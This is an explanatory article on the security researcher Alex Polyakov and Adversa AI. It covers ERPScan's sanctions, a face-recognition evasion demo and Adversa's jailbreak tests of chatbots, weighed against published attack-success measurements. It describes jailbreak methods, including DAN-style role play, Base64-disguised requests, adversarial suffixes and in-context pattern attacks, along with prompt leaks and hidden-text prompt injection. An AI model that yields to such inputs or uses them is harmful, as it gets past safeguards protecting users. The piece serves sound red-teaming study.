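# Alex Polyakov and Adversa AI: jailbreak tests of frontier AI models

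## From business-software security to attacks on AI

Alex Polyakov is a Russian-born security researcher who co-founded Adversa AI, an Israeli company that does AI red teaming, which means attacking AI systems, with permission or for research, to find their weaknesses before others do. Adversa is best known for jailbreaking chatbots, which it has done since 2023. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its guardrails should block. Guardrails are the training and filters meant to prevent harmful answers or actions. Many of Adversa's tests are on frontier models, the most capable available at a given time.

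Polyakov came to this from the security of business software, the programs that large companies use for accounts, payroll and purchasing.

### ERPScan and the 2018 sanctions

Polyakov founded ERPScan and was its chief technology officer. The Amsterdam-based company examined SAP and Oracle software for flaws, according to Computing's *ERPScan named in new US sanctions*. SAP and Oracle are two of the largest makers of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. A flaw in an ERP program is serious because a company keeps so much of its business there. ERPScan's main product searched customers' SAP systems for such flaws. In 2018 Polyakov told Vice that ERPScan had helped software makers fix over 600 vulnerabilities and had presented research at over 100 security conferences. That year Cyber Defense Magazine gave the company a "best product" award in its artificial intelligence and machine learning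 category.

In June 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned ERPScan. Treasury said in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Federal Security Service Enablers* that it did so because Digital Security, a Russian security company, owned or controlled ERPScan, which was its subsidiary as of August 2016. Treasury sanctioned Digital Security for giving material and technological support to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), including work, as of 2015, on a project to increase the offensive cyber capabilities of Russian intelligence. The sanctions blocked any ERPScan property under US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from doing business with the company.

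Treasury named the company but not Polyakov. The three individuals named in the same action all owned or held posts at Divetechnoservices, a supplier of diving equipment. Treasury's entry for ERPScan contains the ownership finding but lists no project for the FSB. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, said the sanctioned entities had improved Russia's capabilities "through their work with the FSB", but he was speaking of five entities together.

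Polyakov denied the ownership and any ties to the Russian government. He told Vice that the only issue was that he and some of his colleagues came from Russia. He said that since 2014 ERPScan had been a private company registered in the Netherlands, with no connection to the other companies on the list. Vice reported that Polyakov had worked for Digital Security before 2014 and that a 2013 trademark record listed Digital Security as the owner of the ERPScan name. Both facts predate the break he described, so they fit his account about as well as Treasury's. The dispute is over who owned ERPScan in 2016, and neither side gave evidence for its claim. When Vice asked for comment, Treasury referred it to the department's press release.

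ERPScan was still on the sanctions list eight years later. Prospector Labs' *FEOC Compliance Certificate* (2026), a screening report drawn from the federal lists, shows it there on 23 June 2026, linked to Digital Security. Treasury has been removing names from its lists since the spring of 2026, but the 84 it removed that July do not seem to include ERPScan. Shalal (2026) reported in *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list* that they were dead people and associated listings, Iraq-related entities from the early 1990s, and two groups of narcotics listings. Further rounds have followed, and US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions* gives a total of over 1,100 listings removed or updated. The June entry therefore confirms ERPScan's status only up to 23 June.

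### Adversa AI and its founders

Adversa AI was in business by April 2021, when Polyakov and Eugene Neelou published a long report on AI security under its name. That summer SecurityWeek's *Becoming Elon Musk* introduced them as co-founders, with Polyakov as chief executive and Neelou as chief technology officer. Polyakov was still using the title of chief executive in May 2025. Adversa AI's *About us* page now lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer, and Daniel Rubinstein as co-founder and chief executive. Rubinstein has started four companies and leads sales strategy, partnerships and product direction. Neelou is not on the page, which gives no date for the company's founding or the change of chief executive.

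Much of Polyakov's published biography comes only from that page. Adversa credits him with twenty years in offensive security, leading teams of over 100 people, and advising trillion-dollar companies. It also calls him a co-inventor of server-side request forgery, a class of attack in which an outsider gets a server to send requests, often to machines the outsider could not reach directly. Adversa says he co-founded an unnamed "AI-driven AppSec vendor" with over 40 awards, presumably ERPScan. In standards work, the page lists him as co-lead of a workstream on AI agents at the industry group CoSAI, a core member of a project on AI vulnerabilities at the software-security foundation OWASP, and vice chair for cyber in an AI chapter of the engineers' association IEEE.

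Adversa AI's boldest claim on the page is that its team needs under four hours to break any frontier model. The company does not define "break" there, or give the number of models and attempts behind the figure. Researchers in the field usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result, rather than the time to first success. If a model refuses 999 attempts and gives way on the thousandth, its attack success rate is only 0.1%, but a fast enough team will still have broken it within four hours. How serious that is depends on what the model produced and whether anyone can reproduce it.

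In 2021 Adversa's work still dealt mostly with pictures. The company has since moved into software that controls coding agents. An AI agent is a model that can use tools and take actions, such as sending email or running code.

### A count of 1,932 papers

Adversa AI's April 2021 report, *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, surveys academic literature. Polyakov and Neelou found 1,932 relevant papers from 2010 to 2019 on arXiv.org, an open repository where researchers post work before or without peer review. They included papers on malicious attacks or defences against them. They left out work on general robustness, on using the same techniques to explain models, and on controlling superintelligence. Fairness papers counted only if they covered attacks or defences.

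The number of papers rose from 20 in 2015 to 56 in 2016, 218 in 2017, 617 in 2018 and 1,002 in 2019. The last two years account for 84% of the decade's papers. Attacks were the subject of 49.0% of the papers and defences of 47.2%, and the rest were surveys and tools.

Polyakov and Neelou sorted the attacks into three classes:

- Manipulation, at 82.6%, covers inputs crafted to make a working model behave wrongly.
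- Infection, at 9.5%, means tampering with the training data or with the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger.
- Exfiltration, at 7.8%, means getting secrets out, such as the training data or the model's inner workings.

Almost all of the first class is a single technique called evasion, which relies on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. Evasion makes up 81.0% of a separate list of the top ten attacks. (The two sets of figures don't quite agree. The infection attacks in the top ten add up to 10.3%, which is more than the 9.5% given for the whole class.)

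The same papers, sorted by what the researchers attacked, look like this:

| Sorted by | Largest shares |
|---|---|
| Area of AI | vision 65%, analytics 18%, language 13%, autonomy 4% |
| Type of data | images 60.8%, text 10.0%, records 5.5%, binary files 4.3%, audio 4.1% |
| Application | classifying images 43.4%, recognising faces 6.7%, analysing data 6.4%, detecting malware 4.3% |
| Industry | internet 23%, cybersecurity 17%, biometrics 16% |

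The table counts research papers, not criminal attacks, but at least one trade outlet read it as a measure of danger. Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* reported that 65% of exploits involving AI target computer vision, and ranked the industries most attractive to criminals. Researchers choose their subjects for many reasons. Image classification has standard public datasets and well-known models, and a fooled image classifier makes a good figure for a paper. Adversa gave a similar explanation, that images are easier to attack and the evidence is visible.

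Adversa AI stated openly in the report's method section that its main goal was to analyse trends and research interest. Neelou told Dark Reading, for its article *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*, that most of the corpus came from academia and that real attacks of this sort were not yet numerous. He added that some of the papers described attacks on real products and online services. This counts in the report's favour, because an attack on a live commercial service is better evidence of a weakness than one on a toy model, though it doesn't show that anyone outside a laboratory is exploiting that weakness.

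The report's reasoning is weak where it infers risk from the number of papers. Polyakov and Neelou argue that heavily studied applications are in danger because attackers find them attractive, and that lightly studied ones "might be at greater risk" because fewer people are building defences for them. Either could be true in a given case. But if an application is in danger whether it has many papers or few, the number of papers can't show how much risk it faces, and the conclusion that the industry is "terrifyingly unprepared" needs other support.

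The report does include six real incidents, but they don't fill the gap. Three involve no attacker: Tesla's Autopilot crashes, an LG home robot that stopped responding on stage, and the retailer Target's use of purchase histories to predict pregnancies. The closest to an evasion attack is Hong Kong protesters' use of masks and make-up to avoid face recognition, which is very different from making imperceptible changes to pixels.

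Biometric Update misread the percentages, but it did warn that the report was part of the company's marketing and relied in places on the opinions of Adversa's own team. That is a reason to separate the report's tallies from its evaluative language, but not to distrust the tallies, which anyone could in principle redo.

### Adversarial Octopus

Two months later Adversa staged an evasion attack of its own, on face recognition, and named it Adversarial Octopus.

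A face recognition model turns a photo of a face into a long list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. To identify a new face, the system looks for the closest stored list. The list depends on every pixel, in ways that have little to do with how people look at faces. An attacker can therefore change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice, each in the direction that moves the list slightly closer to another person's. Together, these changes can make the system identify the photo as that person, even though it looks unchanged to a human viewer.

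Working out the right directions is fairly easy for someone who has the model. Adversa did not have the model it was after, so it tuned its changes on a collection of other face recognition models and counted on them to carry over, as described in Adversa AI's *Face Recognition Attack Demo* (June 2021). Models trained for the same job tend to share blind spots, and a change that fools several of them has a decent chance of fooling one that the attacker has never seen. Security researchers call this a black-box attack, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the target's insides. (Polyakov seems to have used the phrase differently with one reporter, to mean that even Adversa didn't fully understand how its own system altered the images.)

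The target was PimEyes, a public search engine for faces with a database of more than 900 million images. Adversa altered a photo of Polyakov, and PimEyes matched it to Elon Musk. A company's own demonstration video is weak evidence, since outsiders can't see the failed attempts. A Vice reporter also tried the attack for *Hackers Fool Facial Recognition Into Thinking I’m Mark Zuckerberg*, sending Adversa a photo and uploading the altered version to PimEyes, which returned pictures of Zuckerberg. This was not a replication, because Adversa altered the photo, but it makes it hard to believe that the Musk result was staged or a lucky accident.

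The attack worked on at least two faces and one search engine, but Adversa published no success rate and no number of attempts. It did not say whether some faces are harder to disguise than others, or whether the changes survive when a website shrinks and compresses the picture. Neelou told SecurityWeek that the attack had worked "surprisingly well" on PimEyes among other platforms, and that most of the open-source models and online services Adversa had tested were vulnerable. He gave no names or figures for the others. Adversa also withheld the code, citing responsible disclosure, the practice of warning the makers of a flawed product before telling the public. Neelou promised a white paper with the technical details. At the time of the announcement, the only evidence available to outsiders was a video, a blog post and one reporter's photo.

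Adversa AI also claimed that the exploit would transfer to any application that deals with faces, that criminals could use it to get past identity checks at banks, and that the same approach would work on physical objects such as sunglasses. The demonstration covered none of this. Biometric Update's *Black box ploy to fool face biometrics announced by AI security firm* pointed out a problem with the bank example: identity checks mostly compare one face with one stored face, while PimEyes compares one face with a whole database. The attack works on a search engine if Musk comes up as a good match among millions. A bank can set a strict threshold for a single comparison, and it will often insist on taking the picture itself, which leaves the attacker no file to alter.

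Shawn Shan, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, co-created Fawkes, a free tool that alters photos to protect people from face recognition. He told Vice that Adversa's technique looked feasible against publicly available systems, though the most advanced ones might prove harder. He also said he had never seen anyone commit fraud with methods like these, because there were easier ways around an online identity check. Polyakov argued that his technique was new because it turned one person into another, while other tools only hid a person. That difference is real, and it is the part of his claim that the Zuckerberg photo supports.

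### From photographs to prompts

The ten attacks covered in the 2021 report do not include jailbreaks. Text made up only a tenth of the data in its papers, and the chatbots that later made Adversa known did not yet exist. Polyakov and Neelou predicted that language systems would draw more attacks as they matured. Adversa AI wrote that vulnerabilities in ordinary software often come from a failure to filter commands properly, and that filtering is much harder with AI because a command can be a picture, a sound or a piece of text.

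Chatbots are an extreme case of this problem, because instructions and ordinary material both reach the model as text. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model and is normally hidden from the user. A prompt leak occurs when someone who should not see the system prompt obtains it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. With a plain chatbot, this may only produce a bad answer, but it can make an AI agent send an email or delete a file.

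Attackers most value universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions or many models with little change. Success across questions is not evidence of success across models, or the reverse. For example, an input that gets the same forbidden answer from five models may fail on the next question.

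## The 2023 jailbreaks of GPT-4 and other chatbots

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Adversa AI had published a jailbreak of it by the next day. Adversa reported that the jailbreak took one hour in the subtitle of *GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack, Prompt injection, Content moderation bypass*, but a few hours in the text. A month later, the company gave the figure as two hours.

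Adversa's testers first tried DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a popular jailbreak in which the user asks the chatbot to play a character with no rules. The latest version of DAN still worked on the previous model, GPT-3.5, but failed on GPT-4. The testers then combined some of their older tricks with new ones and, after a few tries, had a working jailbreak, which they named RabbitHole. It got GPT-4 to endorse violence, write demeaning text about gay people and draft phishing emails.

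Adversa AI also reported a prompt leak, which it called "prompt injection". The testers asked GPT-4 for the opening of its system prompt and got an answer. They reported no check that it was genuine, and a model can generate a plausible but false one. In another test, they gave GPT-4 a secret, instructed it not to reveal the secret, and then got it to do so. Adversa presented this as a hypothetical example of what could happen to a bank's customer-service chatbot.

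One success is enough to show that a guardrail can fail, and Adversa had several within hours of GPT-4's release. Its post gave no count beyond "a few tries", so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would fail. Press coverage emphasized the speed. SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of an April 2023 Wired article, opens with the fact that Polyakov needed a couple of hours to jailbreak GPT-4.

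### A "universal" jailbreak

On 13 April Adversa AI published a jailbreak meant to work on as many chatbots as possible. *Universal LLM Jailbreak* showed it working on GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing. "Universal" means across models, not across questions. The jailbreak combined role play with an old trick for getting past keyword filters.

The main test question was how to hotwire a car. GPT-4, Bard and Claude all answered it. Bing did too when asked for more detail, but the testers then found that it would explain hotwiring without any jailbreak. They switched to a question about making an illegal drug, confirmed that Bing refused it when asked directly, and got an answer with the jailbreak.

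That check matters because a chatbot that would have answered anyway hasn't been jailbroken. Adversa reported one only for Bing. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* notes that ChatGPT refuses the hotwiring question when asked directly, but Bard and Claude still lack a check. Bing ran on GPT-4, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), so the test of four chatbots covered three companies' models, with GPT-4 in both ChatGPT and Bing.

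Adversa set no formal standard for success. It counted a chatbot as jailbroken if the chatbot gave some information on the topic instead of refusing, and did not report checking whether the information was correct. It also did not report a success rate or the number of attempts. Each of the four chatbots responded to one question at least once with such information, but might have done so without the jailbreak. Adversa called the jailbreak "hopefully universal" and admitted that it was not perfect.

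The testers wrote in the post that many methods that easily got past ChatGPT's restrictions had failed on Claude, and they guessed that Anthropic had designed safety in from the start. They didn't count those failures, so the published jailbreak is the one that succeeded out of an unknown number tried. That makes it poor evidence of how easily Claude could be broken.

### Three families of attack

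A year later, in Adversa AI's *LLM Red Teaming*, the company sorted jailbreaks into three families:

- Linguistic attacks use persuasion and role play, much as a con artist would with a person. They appeared within days of ChatGPT's launch.
- Programming attacks borrow from software security. The attacker disguises a forbidden request as a piece of code or data, so that the model puts the meaning together but a filter looking for bad words finds none.
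- Adversarial attacks exploit the way a model represents text as numbers. Two inputs that look nothing alike to a person can be nearly the same to the model, so an attacker can search for a string that looks meaningless and still has the forbidden effect.

The adversarial family is the text version of the altered photographs in Adversa's 2021 work. The universal jailbreak of April 2023 combined the other two families. When Adversa reused it as a test in 2024, it still worked, at least partly, on six of seven chatbots.

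### Why safety training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced two seemingly unrelated tricks, role play and disguised text, to the way companies train chatbots. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. It then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and his co-authors proposed two ways the refusals can fail.

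They called one of them competing objectives. An attacker words a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlikely to follow from the text so far. The model's safety training then favours a refusal while the rest of its training favours an answer, and the model sometimes answers. One of their attacks got GPT-4 to open its reply agreeably, which made a refusal less likely to follow. It worked on 22% of harmful requests, compared with 6% when they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting.

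The other failure is mismatched generalization, where safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can process. GPT-4 can decode Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few examples of refusing Base64 requests. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and only 3% of the time on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't decode them. So a more capable model can be easier to attack. However, one popular role-play jailbreak worked better on the weaker model, succeeding on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4, which fits Adversa's experience with DAN.

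Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, and each new ability creates another area that safety training may not reach. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't catch a request written in it. They couldn't inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so their explanation is a hypothesis, but it has decent indirect support because the success rate dropped when they changed one ingredient of an attack.

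Wei and colleagues' results also suggest why Adversa's mixture worked. Role play exploits competing objectives, and a disguised topic exploits mismatched generalization. Their strongest combined attack succeeded on 94% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3, far more than most of the simple attacks. They cited Adversa's April post but did not include its jailbreak among their 30 methods, so their results support the general approach of combining attacks, not Adversa's particular result.

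Their figures for Claude closely match Adversa's impression. Role play almost never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced five days after Adversa's post. Claude refused even a harmless request under some of the role-play attacks. But at least one of the methods worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

### Why a car theft question might matter

In the April post, Adversa AI raised the fair objection that a chatbot may do little harm by explaining how to hotwire a car, since anyone can look that up. It replied that the topic does not matter, because the jailbreak demonstrates "a fundamental security vulnerability" of language models to manipulation of their logic. This reply rests on an argument by Polyakov with three premises.

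Polyakov starts from the claim that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of both software and people. Hackers exploit flaws in programs, and con artists exploit flaws in human judgement. He treats AI as a third kind of target, open to both sorts of attack and to odd combinations of them. This is a good description of what works, since his own jailbreak was such a combination, but *Jailbroken* offers a better explanation, because Polyakov doesn't say why a model should resemble a gullible person. The comparison with software can also mislead, because programmers can reliably stop SQL injection, the classic attack on databases, by keeping commands apart from data, and chatbots have no such separation.

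The next premise is that a harmless-looking jailbreak proves a general flaw. If a trick gets a chatbot to explain hotwiring, Polyakov expects similar tricks to work for requests that matter more. Adversa tested only one or two questions, which is too few to establish that. The best evidence for it from 2023 is in *Jailbroken*, where the combined attack that did best on GPT-4 also worked on 93% of 317 further requests. Wei and colleagues did not look at those requests until they had collected the results.

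Finally, Polyakov argues that the flaw becomes dangerous once businesses let models make decisions, because attackers will then care more about what a model does than what it says. Jailbreaks support only part of this argument. They show that a user can override the developer's rules, which is a risk for a bank whose customers use its chatbot. They do not show that an outsider can take over a model someone else is using. That requires prompt injection, which is more serious when the target is an AI agent. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had already found a minor example. He told MIT Technology Review that he had hidden white text on his web page asking Bing to mention a cow, and that a biography of him generated by GPT-4 later did so.

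### Measured attacks from Carnegie Mellon

Adversa's post doesn't report how reliably its jailbreak works across questions and models, which is what matters if the topic of a jailbreak doesn't. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023), from Carnegie Mellon University and collaborators, reported such a figure for a different attack. The researchers had a computer search for strings of characters that, added to a harmful request, make a model likely to comply. They ran the search on small open models, whose inner workings they could see, and then tried the strings on commercial ones. Adversa's 2021 attack on face recognition relied on the same kind of transfer between models.

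They tested 388 harmful requests, first without any attack and then with up to four strings, and counted a success if any string worked:

| Model | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 figure makes the attack look more effective than it was, because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers from that model each time and needed only one to comply. Even so, the table shows how much the attack increased compliance and how widely it worked across questions, which Adversa's demonstration can't show. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without the attack, as Bing did with the hotwiring request. The attack's success varied widely between models, and anyone who tried it a few times on Claude 2 would probably have seen it fail.

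A company can block a particular automatically generated string, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz (2023) of the New York Times that an attacker can quickly make as many new ones as they like. "There is no obvious solution," he said. Adversa's jailbreak took human ingenuity, though it was readable and easy to adapt. Adversa's broader claim, that one jailbreak can work on several companies' models, has held up. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, later described two jailbreaks that worked on many vendors' systems with almost identical wording, which it considered a sign of systemic weakness.

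### GPT-5.4 in 2026

In April 2026, Polyakov and Kuznetsov described a jailbreak called IICL in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*. It uses worked examples to set up a pattern that the model continues instead of refusing. They reported that it succeeded in 24.0% of 200 attempts on GPT-5.4.

This experiment is far better than those of 2023. The 200 attempts consisted of 20 harmful requests, each tried ten times, and GPT-5.4 refused all 20 when asked directly. Polyakov and Kuznetsov defined what counted as a success, used another OpenAI model to score the answers, and told OpenAI about the attack before publishing. They acknowledged that the automated scoring might be biased and that they had tested only one company's models.

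Adversa advertised a bigger number. The headline figure in Adversa AI's *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* is 60%, which comes from a separate survey of ten OpenAI models. It means that three of five topics gave way at least once. In that survey only 1.7% of 172 attempts on GPT-5.4 succeeded. That is three attempts, the fewest that could break three topics. Adversa's defence of the measure is that an attacker needs only one success, but the figure has the same weakness as the company's four-hour claim: it depends on the number of tries. (The announcement also gives 35% for the 200-attempt test, where the revised paper has 24.0%.)

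Adversa AI also claimed that GPT-5.4 was less safe than the older GPT-5, which resisted all 175 attempts. The evidence for this is weak. Under the paper's confidence interval, a model with that record could still fail up to 2.2% of the time, so the survey isn't enough to distinguish it from a model that failed 1.7% of the time. Polyakov and Kuznetsov ran the 200-attempt test only on GPT-5.4.

IICL was not universal across models or kinds of request. It never worked on six of the ten models, and its success rate on GPT-5.4 ranged from 75% for harassment requests to 2% for violence. This counts against Polyakov's 2023 premise, since a jailbreak that works on one kind of request may almost never work on another. Adversa AI has since tried IICL on 100 model configurations from 17 vendors. Other researchers have begun larger measurements; for example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface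 of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses 7,826 harmful requests.

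## The chatbot comparisons of 2024 and 2025

In 2023 Adversa showed that one jailbreak could work on several chatbots. In April 2024 it began scoring chatbots against each other. It repeated the comparison with newer models in February 2025, then tested Grok 3 separately. The press mostly read the results as safety rankings, although each score comes from only four attacks.

### Seven chatbots in April 2024

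Adversa AI tried one attack from each of its three families (linguistic, programming and adversarial), plus the combined jailbreak it had published in 2023. The testers were not looking for new attacks. For the linguistic test they chose a less famous jailbreak similar to DAN, because a company might have blocked DAN itself without fixing the underlying weakness.

| Chatbot | Linguistic | Programming | Adversarial | Combined | Total |
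|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Microsoft Bing | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Google Gemini | no | yes | no | partly | 1.5 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT 4 | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Mistral Le Chat | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| xAI Grok | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |

The adversarial attack failed on every chatbot, and Adversa suspected the reason was that the attack was so well known. ChatGPT returned an error instead of a refusal, which suggested that a filter outside the model had recognised the attack. Adversa noted that ChatGPT might still be vulnerable to other attacks of the same family. The ranking therefore depends on the other three attacks, and Adversa wrote that it was "not a comprehensive comparison".

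### Why the headlines singled out Grok

Grok and Mistral's Le Chat tied for last place on Adversa's list. But The Register's *X's Grok AI is great* reported that Grok was the worst performer, and Adversa's weekly news digest, *Towards Secure AI Week 14*, repeated this.

Polyakov told The Register that, without any jailbreak, Grok would explain how to make a bomb, hotwire a car or extract an illegal drug. The testers needed a question that Grok would refuse, so they asked how to groom a child. Grok refused when they asked directly but answered after the linguistic jailbreak. Polyakov said that at least two of the four methods worked on Grok, but none got a reasonable answer from any other chatbot.

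This is a good reason to put Grok last, but it isn't in the table, which counts successful attacks and not answers given without one. At least two of the three successful attacks on Grok also involved harder questions than Mistral's. The claim about the other chatbots comes only from Polyakov's interview, since Adversa's post doesn't include those tests.

Polyakov also said that he couldn't blame Elon Musk's company for choosing to answer questions about bombs or drugs, but that if it chose to refuse something, the refusal should hold. Adversa's score measures only the security failure of a guardrail that breaks, not the absence of a guardrail, which may be a policy.

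### Reasoning models in February 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Adversa AI's *DeepSeek Jailbreak's*, published on 31 January, describes four successful attacks on R1. According to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, Polyakov said, "Every single method worked flawlessly," and many of the methods had been public for years.

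Four days later, Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) compared R1 with six other models. Adversa wasn't sure whether one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a reasoning model.

| Model | Country | Linguistic | Programming | Adversarial | Combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | US | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | US | no | no | no | no | 0 |
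| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 Max | China | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Moonshot Kimi 1.5 | China | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Gemini Flash 2 Thinking | US | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

Adversa AI concluded that the new Chinese models might have had less safety work than their American counterparts. However, Google's Gemini shared the bottom tier with DeepSeek and Kimi, and did worse than Qwen. Adversa explained that this Gemini was an experimental model that Google had not yet put in its public app, and guessed, perhaps correctly, that this was because safety testing was still under way.

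The post's text and table also disagree. The text lists two successes for the programming attack, on DeepSeek and Qwen, but the table lists four. The table is probably closer, since the same part of the post describes the attack working on Gemini after two requests. For the adversarial attack, the text lists four successes and the table three. If the text is right about that attack, the model missing from the table is either Qwen, which would then join the bottom tier, or one of the three models with no recorded failures.

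Some press coverage made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Cisco, the network equipment company, published its own test of DeepSeek R1 at the same time, using 50 harmful requests, and Wccftech credited those 50 tests to Adversa. 9to5Mac similarly treated the two projects as one.

### Grok 3

Adversa AI tested Grok 3 the week xAI released it. Its *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* reports that a known linguistic jailbreak got answers to three forbidden questions, in more detail than the testers had seen from any earlier reasoning model. A programming attack and an adversarial attack also worked.

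The testers also reported that Grok 3 did not reveal its system prompt when simply asked, but that they used some tricks to obtain what they described as the full text. As with GPT-4 in 2023, they did not report checking that it was genuine. In an email to Victor Tangermann of Futurism, Polyakov called a leaked prompt "the blueprint of how the model thinks", which is an exaggeration. A leaked prompt can help an attacker write around the instructions in it, but much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from training and isn't written in the prompt.

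Adversa's score for Grok 3 is uncertain. Tangermann, in *Researchers Find Elon Musk's New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*, reported that three of four techniques worked. Adversa AI wrote that "every jailbreak approach and every risk was successful", but its post includes only three kinds of attack and leaves out the combined one. Perhaps the combined attack failed and Adversa omitted it. That would fit both accounts, but neither Tangermann nor Adversa names a fourth technique.

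Polyakov told Tangermann that Grok 3's safety was "on par with Chinese LLMs, not Western-grade security". Grok 3's score of three out of four did match Qwen's. But Gemini had scored worse than Qwen two weeks earlier, so Adversa's results support the "Western-grade" label for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for Western companies in general.

### What a score out of four can bear

Suppose the four attacks were independent draws from all the attacks someone might try, and three succeeded against one chatbot and none against another. There are 56 ways to place three successes among the eight attempts, and in eight of them all three fall on the same chatbot. So if the two chatbots were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would still occur one time in seven. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.14. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before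 they call a difference real, so neither the gap between Llama and Grok in 2024 nor the gap between o1 and Qwen in 2025 meets that standard.

The four-to-zero gap between DeepSeek R1 and o1 is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, only under a test that treats the attacks as independent draws. They were not independent, because Adversa chose them, the combined attack borrows from two of the other families, and both models faced the same four. A test that accounts for this pairing gives a p-value of 0.125, even for a four-to-zero gap.

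The results also depend on the number of tries. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 64% chance of recording a "yes", while one who tries it once has a 5% chance. Adversa didn't report how many tries each result took, or whether every model got the same number.

Comparing the two years is even harder. Adversa replaced the adversarial attack in 2025 because the old one no longer worked, so the rise from no successes to three reflects the new attack. It also asked about hotwiring a car in the combined test, which it had not done in 2024. Only the linguistic and programming tests used the same attack and main question in both years. The programming attack worked on ChatGPT in 2024 but failed on both OpenAI models in 2025. This is an encouraging sign for OpenAI, though it is based on only one attack and one question.

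A "yes" can also mean anything from a vague answer to detailed instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by severity, much as security teams rate software flaws. The scheme considers how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

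A small test can still show that guardrails can fail. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran only four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that all four chatbots refused at first, but the testers still obtained information that they judged viable for planning attacks. Adversa's caveat that its 2025 table was "not an exhaustive ranking" is fair but too mild, because four attacks are too few to rank seven models, though they can expose a weak one.

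### Larger tests

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their test of DeepSeek R1 on 31 January 2025, the same day as Adversa's, according to Fortune (2025). They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. People helped check the results. The program found a working jailbreak for all 50, for under $50 in total. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate starts at about 93% for 50 successes out of 50, compared with about 51% for Adversa's four out of four.

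Cisco's test therefore confirms Adversa's finding on DeepSeek, but it undercuts the clean records at the other end of the table. Cisco's program broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36% of requests and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, on 26%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. A model that gave way to 36% of attacks would still survive four random ones about 17% of the time. For 26%, the figure is 30%. (This is only a rough guide, because Cisco's program could try more than once for each request.)

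Cisco's results also weaken the contrast between American and Chinese models. Meta's Llama had come first in Adversa's 2024 ranking, with no successful attacks. Futurism reported that a later version, Llama 3.1, failed on 96% of Cisco's requests. Techzine argued that DeepSeek's weakness had nothing to do with China, and the Llama result is good evidence for that.

Cisco has since run a much bigger comparison. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each, and with 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation. These are some of the attack success rates:

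| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

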